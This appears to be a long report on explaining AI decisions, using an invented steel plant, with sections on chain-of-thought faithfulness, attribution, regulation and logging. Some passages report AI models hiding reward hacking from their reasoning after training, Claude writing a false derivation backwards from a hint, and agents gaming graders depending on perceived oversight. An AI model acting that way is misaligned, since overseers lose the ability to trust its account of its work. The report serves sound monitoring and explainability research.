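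These models are now old, and the experiments used different standards, so the figures don't show whether models are getting better or worse. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests with hints can overstate the problem. But the same basic failure has appeared in many models over three years. If the reasoning for batch 417 doesn't mention who wrote the operator's note, the plant can't conclude that the writer's name had no influence.

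### Training can make reasoning less revealing

A model's chain of thought can become worse evidence after a change in training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google examined an existing small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on the written reasoning. Google looked at reward hacking, which is getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test.

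During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop.

The invented plant could cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If it fine-tuned its model with a penalty whenever the reasoning named an operator, the names might disappear from the text but still affect the recommendations. The plant shouldn't train against a chain of thought that it wants to use as evidence.

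Training that takes the reasoning into account doesn't always do visible damage. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning during some of its training runs, but its analysis found no clear harm. Redwood Research mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

Ordinary progress may also make reasoning less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what its reasoning looks like, called controllability. Models that started out better at predicting text were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some architectural changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement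 learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

There are already signs that AI models are becoming harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A plant that has tested its model's reasoning should therefore repeat the test after every model update.

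### Citations to documents

Many systems search a collection of documents, put the most relevant passages into the prompt, and have the model cite them in its answer. Suppose the invented model writes "Hold: transfer exceeded 15 seconds (heat-treatment procedure, section 4)". The supervisor can open section 4 and check that the rule exists and applies to this batch. This is more useful than a recommendation without a citation, but it only lets the supervisor check the justification, not what led the model to recommend the hold. The model might have recommended it because of the pump and then found a rule to support it.

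To find out whether the passage was a cause, engineers could change the limit in the retrieved copy from 15 seconds to 20 and rerun the model. If the model still recommends a hold just as often, the passage wasn't causing the recommendation. They should also try removing the passage, because the model may have learned similar rules in training. Both tests would miss an uncited document that influenced the answer, so engineers need to repeat them for every passage in the prompt.

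Telling a model to name its sources doesn't reliably fix this. Gema and colleagues instructed models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer. The gap in openness between clues from users and clues from tools narrowed for seven of the 15 models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models became less open about clues from users.

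### Attribution to inputs and training data

Attribution to inputs works much as it does for tree ensembles, except that engineers delete or replace parts of the prompt and repeat each run many times. In the invented reruns of batch 417, changing the oil reading lowered the number of holds from 93 in 100 to 90, and deleting the remark about the noisy pump lowered it to 20. The usual formula for the uncertainty in such a difference is

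standard error = √[ p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of runs for each. For the oil, the difference is 3 points and the standard error is 3.9, so chance could easily explain it. For the pump, the difference is 73 points and the standard error is 4.7. The remark clearly made a hold more likely.

This gives part of a rationale, because it identifies a remark that affected the recommendation, but it doesn't show how the remark did so. Deleting one sentence at a time can also miss a cause. If two operators had mentioned the pump, removing either remark alone might change nothing. Testing every combination of ten sentences would take 102,400 runs, at 100 runs for each of the 1,024 combinations, so the plant would have to test groups of related sentences instead.

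Training data attribution aims to identify which examples made the model behave as it does. The direct test is to retrain the model without those examples and compare the results. This is impractical for explaining a large language model's output about one steel batch, so researchers use estimates that require less computation, but the fidelity of those estimates must be tested separately. The plant could run the direct test on a small model it had trained itself. The results might help an engineer who suspects that old, mislabelled batches are causing bad recommendations, but they would be of little use to a supervisor deciding about batch 417.

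### Tracing the computation itself

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic published in 2025, come closest to showing how a model reached an answer. Researchers first describe the network's activity as a set of features, each of which responds to a recognisable pattern or idea. They then estimate how much each feature strengthened or weakened later features and the final answer, and draw the important links as a graph. The finding about 36 + 59 came from this method.

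Barez and colleagues describe another case, in which a graph of the model's computation exposed a false chain of thought. The researchers gave Claude a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. Its written reasoning looked like a normal derivation, with an intermediate value of 0.8 that led to 4. The graph showed that Claude had worked backwards from the hint and produced 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

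A graph is still a simplified description of the network and can be incomplete or wrong. Researchers test it by suppressing a feature in the real model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. If it does, they have good evidence of a rationale, at least for that part of the computation. Each graph covers a single prompt, so a finding about batch 417 may not apply to batch 418.

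Others are trying to automate this kind of check. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the model's internal computation into words at each token of the reasoning, and train a classifier to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. But the translation is itself an explanation that could be wrong.

All of these methods need access to the model's internals. A plant that uses a closed online service would have to rely on the supplier to run them, and the supplier has an interest in the result. The plant could still delete a sentence from the prompt and rerun it, which needs no such access.

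### When the model acts over many steps

A generative model can also work as an agent that uses tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. Suppose the invented plant lets its model look up the furnace history, search the maintenance emails, retrieve the procedure and set a batch's status to "hold" or "release". The explanation then has to cover a sequence of actions, and a result from ten steps earlier may have caused the last one.

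Small variations matter more in a long sequence. If each step has a 99% chance of going the same way in a rerun, and the steps are independent, a sequence of 20 has only an 82% chance of repeating completely. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a fixed seed controls only the random draws and the numerical differences need a separate fix. An agent's run is also hard to repeat because the outside world changes before an engineer investigates. For example, the oil has cooled, or someone has answered the emails.

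The plant would therefore have to replay the sequence with the recorded tool results. To test whether an email influenced the decision, an engineer would edit it in the recording and let the agent continue from there. The agent may then request information that the plant never recorded, so a simulated tool may have to supply the results for later steps. The engineer can still estimate how often the edit changes the final status by rerunning the sequence many times.

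In an experiment by Gema and colleagues, models were more likely to adapt to a preference without mentioning it when it appeared in a tool result than when it appeared in a user's message. This suggests that an agent's reasoning is least reliable about tool results, where this plant would need it most. If one of the maintenance emails complained about late deliveries, for example, the agent might release batch 417 and discuss only the oil in its reasoning. However, the researchers wrote the tool calls themselves, so the test didn't cover an agent that chooses its own searches.

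Still, reading an agent's reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than reading its actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. The benefit was much smaller when Gema and colleagues asked a model to detect answers tailored to the user. The model scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The reasoning added 0.01 to 0.02 when the clue was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when it came from a tool. A weaker monitoring model gained from the reasoning in both cases. Deliberate cheating may be easier to spot than a slight lean towards the user's opinion.

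Researchers can also explain an agent's behaviour through experiments that vary its situation. *Why do models task game* studies agents that satisfy a task's grader without doing the task as intended. Varying what DeepSeek v4 Pro believed about oversight, the grader's ability and points for partial success changed whether it did this. Such experiments identify causes of the behaviour without relying on the agent's own account. The plant could vary whether the prompt mentions that a supervisor will review the decision.

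### What the plant could claim about batch 417

Suppose the generative version, without any tools, recommended holding batch 417, and the plant kept the full prompt and output. After a few hundred reruns, it could support these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| This model version produced this recommendation from these readings and notes | The log of the original run |
| The model usually recommends holding this batch | 93 holds in 100 reruns, which suggests a true rate between about 86% and 97% |
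| The remark about the pump made a hold much more likely | 20 holds in 100 reruns without it |
| The long transfer had little or no effect on the recommendation | 91 holds in 100 reruns with a transfer time of 10 seconds |
| The plant's procedure required a hold in any case | A recorded transfer time of 16 seconds and a written limit of 15 |

The first claim is about traceability, and the last is a justification that would hold even if the plant had no model. The other three describe causes, but only in terms of how the model behaves. They apply to this prompt and this version of the model, and an update could change them.

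The plant couldn't claim that the model held the batch because of the transfer time, even though the model wrote that it did. It also couldn't claim that the chain of thought listed every factor that influenced the decision. To claim that the operator's identity played no part, it would have to rerun the prompt with other names. None of the reruns can establish that the steel is soft, which requires a laboratory test.

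An honest note to the customer might read: "We held this batch because it took 16 seconds to reach the oil and our limit is 15. Our model also recommended a hold, mostly because an operator had reported a noisy pump."

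## Should explainability requirements depend on the type of model?

The note about batch 417 would probably satisfy a steel customer, but a bank that refuses a loan or a factory that releases medicine also has to satisfy a regulator. Regulators disagree about whether their requirements should depend on the type of model. Some write rules for particular families of model, while others attach a duty to a decision, such as a refusal of credit, whatever model the organisation used.

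### US bank guidance leaves out both ends

In April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and software that follows fixed rules without using such theories. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly.

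Suppose a bank used the three versions from the invented steel line, with loans in place of batches. The guidance would cover the tree ensemble but not the language model or the plant's written rule (hold if the transfer takes more than 15 seconds). The regression is harder to classify. Statistical theory went into fitting its coefficients, but once an engineer has typed them into a spreadsheet, only a few multiplications and additions remain. An examiner would probably still count it as a model because of where the coefficients came from, though the bank could argue that it isn't "complex".

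Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should still determine the controls for anything outside the guidance. Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

The change also removed one of the few explicit US texts on explainability. The OCC's 2021 handbook, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe it, required a bank whose model was hard to evaluate to determine whether the model's explainability was appropriate to its use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, SR 26-2, rescinds that handbook. SR 26-2 mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to assess a model when evaluating its theory isn't practical.

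The bulletin also said the regulators would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. By then, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had asked whether the existing guidance was "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI.

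In November, the OCC published a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to the systems SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC calls these systems "Super Intelligence", a term that here includes ordinary AI. A bank may classify a system by the consequences of failure, how much it can do on its own and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability as one factor among many, alongside reversibility and the effect on customers. The framework creates no new expectations for banks.

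The OCC uses model type to decide which document applies, but within each document the main consideration is how much harm an error could do. Under SR 26-2, models that affect large portfolios or serve important purposes should also receive closer oversight.

### Medicines: static and deterministic models only

The US guidance for banks and a proposed European rule for drug manufacturers both treat generative models separately from other models. The US guidance doesn't cover them, while the European rule would bar manufacturers from using them for critical decisions.

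*Annex 22*, a July 2025 draft from PIC/S, an international scheme of medicines inspectorates, would add a chapter on AI to the rules of good manufacturing practice (GMP). It also serves as the EU's draft. It covers trained models in critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, but only if the models stay fixed in use ("static") and always return the same output for the same input ("deterministic"). The draft says manufacturers shouldn't use other trained models, including generative AI and large language models, in critical applications. They may use them for less critical work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

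The requirement for a static model is justified because a model that keeps learning soon differs from the one the factory tested. The requirement for determinism is useful but less well targeted, because repeatability doesn't measure how well anyone can explain a model. The draft accepts a static neural network that inspects photographs of tablets, even though nobody can follow its millions of multiplications. It excludes large language models by name, as though the exclusion followed from the two requirements. However, Thinking Machines Lab made a large language model fully repeatable, and with frozen parameters such a model would meet both.

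The draft has two clauses on explainability for the models it allows. During testing, the system should record which features of the test data contributed to each classification, using SHAP, LIME or heat maps where applicable. People who approve the test results should also review these features to check that the model relies on relevant ones.

Neither clause requires an explanation for a particular batch in production. It makes sense to use attributions in testing, because a reviewer who sees a large one for an irrelevant input can investigate. A chart without one is much weaker evidence that the model ignores irrelevant inputs. Tests by Bilodeau and colleagues showed that SHAP can miss an input that matters, so a model could rely on the rack number and still pass the review. Swapping the rack numbers and rerunning the model would serve the purpose of the second clause better. The draft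 allows such a test, but an inspector with a checklist may well look for a SHAP chart.

### Will the medicines rule change?

The consultation closed on 7 October 2025, and many comments asked for a rule based on risk instead of a categorical ban. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, an interview published on 29 May, O'Connell (2026) asked Brendan Cuddy about these comments. Cuddy chairs the inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA). He said the drafting group had to decide whether the text could move away from the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models. The text would then consider a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and how manufacturers could reduce the risks.

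Cuddy described a choice without promising a result. EMA held an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July on topics including human oversight and possible routes to approval for adaptive and probabilistic models. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, a news item about the workshop, the agency was reassessing its position on generative AI. The software vendor Scilife notes that the workshop did not amend the draft, and IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) reported in August that no final text had replaced it.

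### Does the EU's AI Act cover a linear regression?

The requirements of the EU's AI Act depend on both a system's use and its technique. The Act's strictest duties for ordinary systems apply to "high-risk" ones, which it identifies largely by their use, such as scoring people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants or evaluating workers. Technique partly determines whether the Act applies at all, because it covers only AI systems, and its definition requires these to *infer* from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The draft Annex 22 repeats this definition in its glossary.

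In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on this definition. Paragraph 42 covers systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up and approximate traditional optimisation methods, and gives linear and logistic regression as examples of these methods. The Commission accepts that these systems can infer, but places them outside the definition because they don't go beyond "basic data processing".

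On a broad reading, this exempts regression models in general. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, is a standard technique for credit scoring. A lender that used it would then have no high-risk duties under the Act, even though the Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk.

On a narrow reading, the paragraph covers only software that helps to solve optimisation problems faster. Its other examples fit this reading, since they describe learned shortcuts for heavy computations. A regression that scores loan applicants would then not be covered, because it doesn't speed up a computation.

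The narrow reading fits the Act as a whole better, because it would be strange to list credit scoring as high-risk and then exempt a method that lenders have used for decades. However, the paragraph also treats many years of established use as a sign that a system is only basic data processing, which supports the opposite reading. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU Court of Justice would make the final decision.

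The dispute doesn't affect batch 417, because predicting the hardness of steel isn't a listed use. But suppose the invented plant used a model to rank operators by how slowly they moved batches, and cut the bonuses of the slowest. Evaluating workers is a listed use, so the ranking would be high-risk if a tree ensemble produced it. Although the operators would lose the same money if a regression produced it, whether the ranking was high-risk would then depend on paragraph 42.

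### Rules that follow the decision

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, "you failed to reach the qualifying score" isn't a sufficient reason. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and to include every principal one. In ISO/IEC's terms, the applicant is entitled to a rationale, not just a justification.

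The same duty applies whether a lender relies on loan officers, scorecards or neural networks. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders can't excuse a vague notice by saying their algorithm is too complex to understand. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it would remain even if the agency withdrew the circular. SR 26-2 doesn't remove it for generative models. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's November framework, the technology doesn't change a bank's underlying legal obligations.

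Regulation B's commentary gives guidance specific to scoring systems. A lender may identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they give results substantially similar to either of these.

These two methods can give different reasons even for a simple regression. Batch 417 lost 2.5 points to warm oil, 1.8 to slow transfer and 0.2 to the cool furnace. If the average batch loses nothing, the main reason is the warm oil. But batches scoring just above 50 might lose an average of 2.4 points to oil, 0.6 to transfer and 0.9 to the furnace. Compared with them, batch 417 lost only 0.1 points more to oil but 1.2 more to transfer, so the main reason is the slow transfer. For a credit application, the commentary would allow a notice giving either reason.

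The EU Court of Justice has interpreted a similar right under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a company might meet the requirement by telling the person how much different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the relevant authority or court, which then balances both sides' interests.

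The ruling applies regardless of model type, and using an interpretable model doesn't guarantee compliance. A lender that sent applicants only its regression equation could fail to comply. A lender using a tree ensemble could comply by giving applicants a counterfactual that it had checked by rerunning the model.

This right under the GDPR concerns decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person used a high-risk system's output. It gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, except critical infrastructure, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

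The explanation must cover the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. It might not have to cover why the model produced its output. For example, a lender could explain that a loan officer refused an application because of a low score, and list the officer's other reasons, without explaining why the score was low. It isn't clear whether a court would accept this.

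The high-risk duties, which include logging and technical documentation, were due to apply from August 2026. According to Singh's *Two Regulators Blinked. The Agent Fleet Did Not*, political agreement to postpone them was reached on 7 May 2026, three weeks after the US guidance appeared. The amendment took effect on 27 July. It moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so although it isn't one of the postponed duties, it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

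### The case for naming model types

Rules based on model type are easy to apply. An inspector can usually find out in a few minutes whether a factory's model is a language model and whether it keeps learning in use. Deciding whether an application is "critical" takes longer, and the organisation that makes the first judgement has a stake in the answer. SR 26-2, for example, lets banks deem some of their own models immaterial and then do little more than identify those models and monitor their performance.

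Some failures are also specific to certain types of model. Unlike a linear regression, a language model can write a plausible but false account of its own reasoning. A rule meant to prevent people from relying on such accounts can reasonably mention the models that write them. A type-based rule can also name an exact test, such as 100 reruns of the same prompt. A rule that covers every type has to use words like "appropriate", and the plant and its supplier may then argue for months about what that means.

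Rudin's preference for interpretable models provides another argument for rules that make complicated models harder to use. If simple models are often as accurate on tabular data, such rules might sacrifice little accuracy and prevent some unnecessary opacity. But requiring developers to compare the two would achieve much of this without a ban. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that developers should have to justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on a simpler one in a variety of scenarios.

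### Ways around a type-based rule

Suppose a rule bars the invented plant from using its language model for releases. The engineers leave out the operators' notes and ask the model in advance about every combination of 41 oil temperatures, 26 transfer times and 41 furnace temperatures. They save the 43,706 recommendations in a table and delete the model. The table is static and deterministic, and the line never generates any text, but still nobody knows the reason for any entry. A bank that did the same could nevertheless argue that its table was rule-based software outside SR 26-2.

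Regulators could close this gap by examining how the engineers made the table, but systems that mix model types would still be a problem. Suppose the language model reads the operators' notes and outputs only "pump fault: yes" or "pump fault: no", and the regression subtracts 1.5 points for a yes. The regression's part is fully explained, but if the language model misreads "pump fixed" as a fault, the slip will show a 1.5-point deduction for a fault that doesn't exist. A rule that covers the regression and exempts the language model would miss the part that most needs checking.

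Simple systems can also do serious harm, as in the OCC's example of a simple agent that can start transactions. If someone enters the limit for transfer time as 51 seconds instead of 15, the written rule will keep releasing slow batches. A lender's rule to refuse everyone from a certain postcode is completely transparent and may be illegal. Neither rule counts as a model under SR 26-2, although other laws and controls may apply.

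A ban by type can also keep out a model that would do the job better. Suppose the language model, which can read the remark about the noisy pump, catches 18 of 20 soft batches in a fair test, and the ensemble catches 14. Under a rule like the draft Annex 22, the plant would have to use the ensemble and let four more soft batches through. The draft already requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, which implies that performance can be tested. Yet it bars language models from critical uses regardless of their test results.

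A temporary ban may still be justified despite this objection. A test with 20 soft batches provides little evidence about rare failures, and in medicine a rare failure can kill. But a ban on those grounds should depend on what the tests can establish, and it should have a review date because generative models and the methods for testing them are changing quickly.

### When risk scores demand the impossible

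Many financial regulators ask organisations to score the risk of each model, with stricter requirements for higher scores, instead of imposing bans. The score usually depends on the model's complexity as well as its use. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority counts a lack of explainability as one factor in a model's complexity.

Suppose the invented plant scores each version from one to three for the consequences of an error and again for complexity, and requires a full explanation of any model that scores five or more in total. Releasing steel scores three for consequences whichever version is used. With complexity added, the regression scores four, the ensemble five and the language model six. The plant therefore requires a full explanation of the language model, which is the hardest to explain, but not of the regression, which would be easy to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call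 this result "somewhat" ironic.

It's reasonable to count opacity as a risk, because hidden faults are harder to find. The problem is the response to a high risk score, which should be more scrutiny of any kind that works, such as more reruns or laboratory tests, or tighter limits on what the model may do.

The FSI paper suggests that regulators could grant a waiver for a complex model that doesn't fully meet their explainability standards if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The gap in explainability would have to be limited, and regulators would also consider how risky the use is. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests (some by outsiders), closer human oversight, and circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme situations. If the use could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would also have to be ready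 to withdraw the model quickly.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a different compromise for models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. Regulators could allow complex models only for certain kinds of exposure, or apply a stricter output floor. Under Basel III, the international standard, a bank's models can't lower its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If the formulas give 100 and the models give 60, the bank has to use 72.5. With an 85% floor for complex models, it would have to use 85. A stricter floor wouldn't make the model easier to explain, but it would limit how far an unexplained error could reduce the bank's required capital.

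The steel plant could use the same idea by letting the language model add holds but never release a batch that the written procedure would hold. The model could then delay good batches, but it couldn't let through any soft ones that the procedure would have caught. This protection would weaken if supervisors checked less carefully than before.

The proposed waivers would be hard to apply because there is no standard measure of whether a gap in explainability is "limited". A large language model's gap would probably be too large by any measure, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves expect that a lack of explainability may confine language models to low-risk activities. Many other models would fail the performance condition. In the heart survey, the most accurate model beat the additive one by only a thousandth, which could hardly justify a waiver.

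### Let the use set the requirement and the model type set the evidence

A better rule would set the same explainability requirements for every type of model, based on the decision and what could go wrong. The evidence an organisation could use to meet those requirements would depend on the type of model.

Existing guidance already contains some of this. Under SR 26-2, a bank may evaluate the theory behind some models and rely on benchmarks or interpretability measures for others. Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute say the appropriate level of explanation depends on what needs explaining, the audience, the importance of the use and the complexity of the model. The Swiss regulator FINMA examined explainability more closely where a firm had to justify decisions to outsiders such as clients or auditors.

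On the hypothetical production line, the requirements would depend on what the model was used for. If the laboratory tested every batch and the model only decided which to test first, the plant would need little more than a record of how well the testing order worked. If the model's recommendation could send untested steel to a customer, the plant would have to meet the requirements in the table, which are the same for all three versions of the model.

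| Requirement for releasing untested steel | Linear regression | Tree ensemble | Generative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant facts must not affect the recommendation | Check the list of inputs, and test whether any of them stands in for an irrelevant fact | Swap irrelevant inputs such as the rack number on past batches and count the changes | Change names and wording in the notes, with many runs of each version |
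| The supervisor must know what would turn a hold into a release | Solve the equation | Change one reading at a time until the recommendation changes | Compare the share of holds with and without each reading or remark |
| The same case must get the same recommendation | Recalculate the score | Rerun the saved version | Agree on a minimum share of matching reruns beforehand |
| The model must not handle cases it wasn't built for | Check the range of each reading | Check ranges, and flag combinations that were rare in training | Do both, and also test with contradictory or irrelevant notes |
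| Few soft batches may reach customers | Compare released batches with laboratory results | The same | The same |

The last row is identical for every version because it concerns the steel. In the other rows, the generative version needs much more work. An engineer can find out whether the rack number affected the ensemble's recommendation for one batch with only one rerun for each of the other racks. Suppose the language model holds the batch in 93% of runs, and the engineer wants to know whether changing the operator's name shifts that rate by one percentage point. The engineer would need about 5,200 runs with each name for a one-point difference to equal two standard errors.

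The extra work is fair because the plant chose a model that is harder to test. However, if the required evidence depends on the model type, an organisation could use this to justify weaker evidence for an opaque model, such as by reporting no effect after 20 reruns instead of 5,000. The rule should therefore set the largest acceptable error before anyone chooses the test.

Classifying by use has other weaknesses. A language model bought to draft emails may be answering customers' complaints a month later without anyone having reclassified it. Singapore's financial regulator notes that generative models have a wider range of uses than conventional ones, and that correct answers to test against are hard to find for some of those uses. The plant would have to classify each use separately and stop staff from adding new uses without permission. Managers might also call a use minor to avoid work,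 as they can under SR 26-2, so someone independent should approve the classification.

### Uses that need a rationale

This approach fails when the use requires evidence that nobody can produce for the chosen model. A refusal of credit in the United States is probably such a case, because the lender has to give every principal reason that actually led to the refusal. If a language model reads the whole application, including letters and bank statements, and recommends refusal, the lender can delete the applicant's income or change the address and measure the effect. This may reveal several real causes, but it can't show that no principal reason is missing. The model's chain of thought can't show this either, because it may omit an influence, as those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did in the 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues.

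Neither more monitoring nor an FSI-style waiver would solve this problem. A circuit breaker can stop a model that refuses too many people, but it doesn't explain why a particular applicant was refused. The lender owes that explanation to the applicant, so a bank regulator can't waive the duty, even if it is satisfied with the model's overall performance. At present, a lender that takes this duty seriously shouldn't let a generative model make or effectively determine the lending decision.

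Loan officers don't always know their own reasons either, and the law accepts the reasons they write down, so it is fair to object that stricter requirements for models are a double standard. But that is a reason to check loan officers more carefully. A lender can at least require them to decide on a short list of recorded factors, while a language model given 40 pages of documents has no such list.

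In practice, the result looks like a ban on one type of model. Unlike the draft Annex 22, however, it would also apply to a tree ensemble with 200 inputs if the lender couldn't identify the model's principal reasons, and it would end without a change in the law once somebody showed that a generative model's principal reasons could be found reliably.

A rule that names no model type can still effectively ban one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires banks to treat a third-party model as unfit for purpose if they don't fully understand it. A bank that took this literally could hardly buy any large language model, even to summarise meetings. Under Japan's guidelines, the validation of such a model may have to rely on the best available information. That is enough for meeting summaries but not for loan refusals, so neither standard should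 apply to every use.

A lender can still use a generative model for part of the work. The model could extract the applicant's income, debts and missed payments from the documents, with a link to the page where each figure appears. A person could check the figures, and a regression or a short list of rules could then make the decision from those figures alone. This would let the lender give the actual reasons for the decision and correct them if a figure turned out to be wrong. The lender would have to keep the loan officer from seeing any recommendation from the language model, because that could become an unrecorded reason for the decision.

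## What must be recorded so that a decision can be traced?

A lender can correct a wrong figure in a loan decision only if it kept the figure and a link to the page it came from. Someone has to choose which records to keep before anybody knows which decisions will be disputed. One way to choose is to imagine a dispute and identify the records needed to settle it.

### Working back from batch 431

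On 9 March, the invented steel plant releases batch 431 while using its linear regression. On 22 September, a part made from that batch cracks in the customer's machine, and the customer's laboratory finds the steel is soft. An engineer at the plant looks up the batch number and traces the decision back from its latest step.

A supervisor released the batch at 14:12, as the model recommended. The model recommended release because the predicted hardness was 50.5, above the cut-off of 50. Version 14 of the regression made that prediction from an oil temperature of 78 °C, a transfer time of 14 seconds and a furnace temperature of 840 °C. The engineer repeats the calculation, 54 − 1.8 − 1.2 − 0.5, and gets 50.5 again, so the model worked as designed.

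The fault occurred one step earlier. The oil thermometer stopped reporting at 14:02, five minutes before the batch reached the oil, and the data-cleaning program filled the gap with the last good value. When the thermometer resumed at 14:09, it read 84 °C. With that reading, the prediction would have been 49.9 and the recommendation would have been to hold.

If the plant had logged only the numbers that reached the model, the engineer would have seen only a correct calculation on plausible readings. The log must therefore also include the raw readings and what the cleaning program did to them. For batch 431, the log might contain the following.

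| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Entry, case and event | Entry 88210, batch 431, "recommendation" |
| Time | 2026-03-09, 14:07:31, one hour ahead of UTC |
| Source | Line 2, scoring program 3.8 |
| Raw inputs | Oil: no reading since 14:02 (sensor T-07). Transfer: 14 s (crane timer C-02). Furnace: 840 °C (sensor F-01) |
| Preprocessing | Cleaning program 5.1 set the oil to its last good value, 78 °C |
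| Model and configuration | Hardness regression version 14, configuration 9 |
| Output and confidence | Predicted hardness 50.5, standard error 1.1 |
| Threshold and recommendation | Hold below 50.0; release |
| Severity | Warning: one input filled in |
| Human action (entry 88214) | 14:12:05, supervisor S-12 accepted the recommendation |
| Final outcome (entry 95377) | 2026-09-22, customer's laboratory measured a hardness of 46 |

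The last two rows are separate entries because at 14:07 nobody knew what the supervisor would do or what a laboratory would find. The plant adds them later without changing the first entry, and the batch number links all three.

The standard error is easy to leave out of the record, but it affects how a reviewer would judge the decision. If the model's errors are normally distributed, a prediction of 50.5 with a standard error of 1.1 means there was about a one in three chance that the true hardness was below 50. A supervisor who released the batch knowing this made a different decision from one who saw only the word "release".

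Much of this matches the draft international standard on AI logs, which ISO/IEC (2025) put to a vote in November 2025. The draft lists a timestamp, a source identifier, an event code, the content and a severity level as possible parts of an entry. It also requires timestamps to be accurate enough for their use. If the crane's clock on the invented line ran three minutes fast, the engineer would conclude that the batch entered the oil after the thermometer came back, and would match it with the wrong reading.

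The log should also record when a thermometer fails to give an expected reading. *prEN 18229-1*, a draft standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur.

### What a generative model adds

The tree ensemble could use the same fields with a different version number. The generative version needs them too, along with several others.

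| Additional record | What to keep | What it lets an investigator check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | Its version, and the full text sent to the model | Whether someone had reworded the instructions |
| Retrieved documents | Identifier, version and the passages used | Whether the model saw the current procedure or an old one |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, seed and length limit | Whether a rerun uses the same conditions, since repeated prompts can give different outputs |
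| Supplier's model version | The exact version that the service reports | Whether the supplier had changed the model |
| Tool calls | Each request, its parameters and its result, in order | What the model had learned before it acted |
| Approvals | Who approved which action, and what the screen showed them | Whether a person really authorised it |

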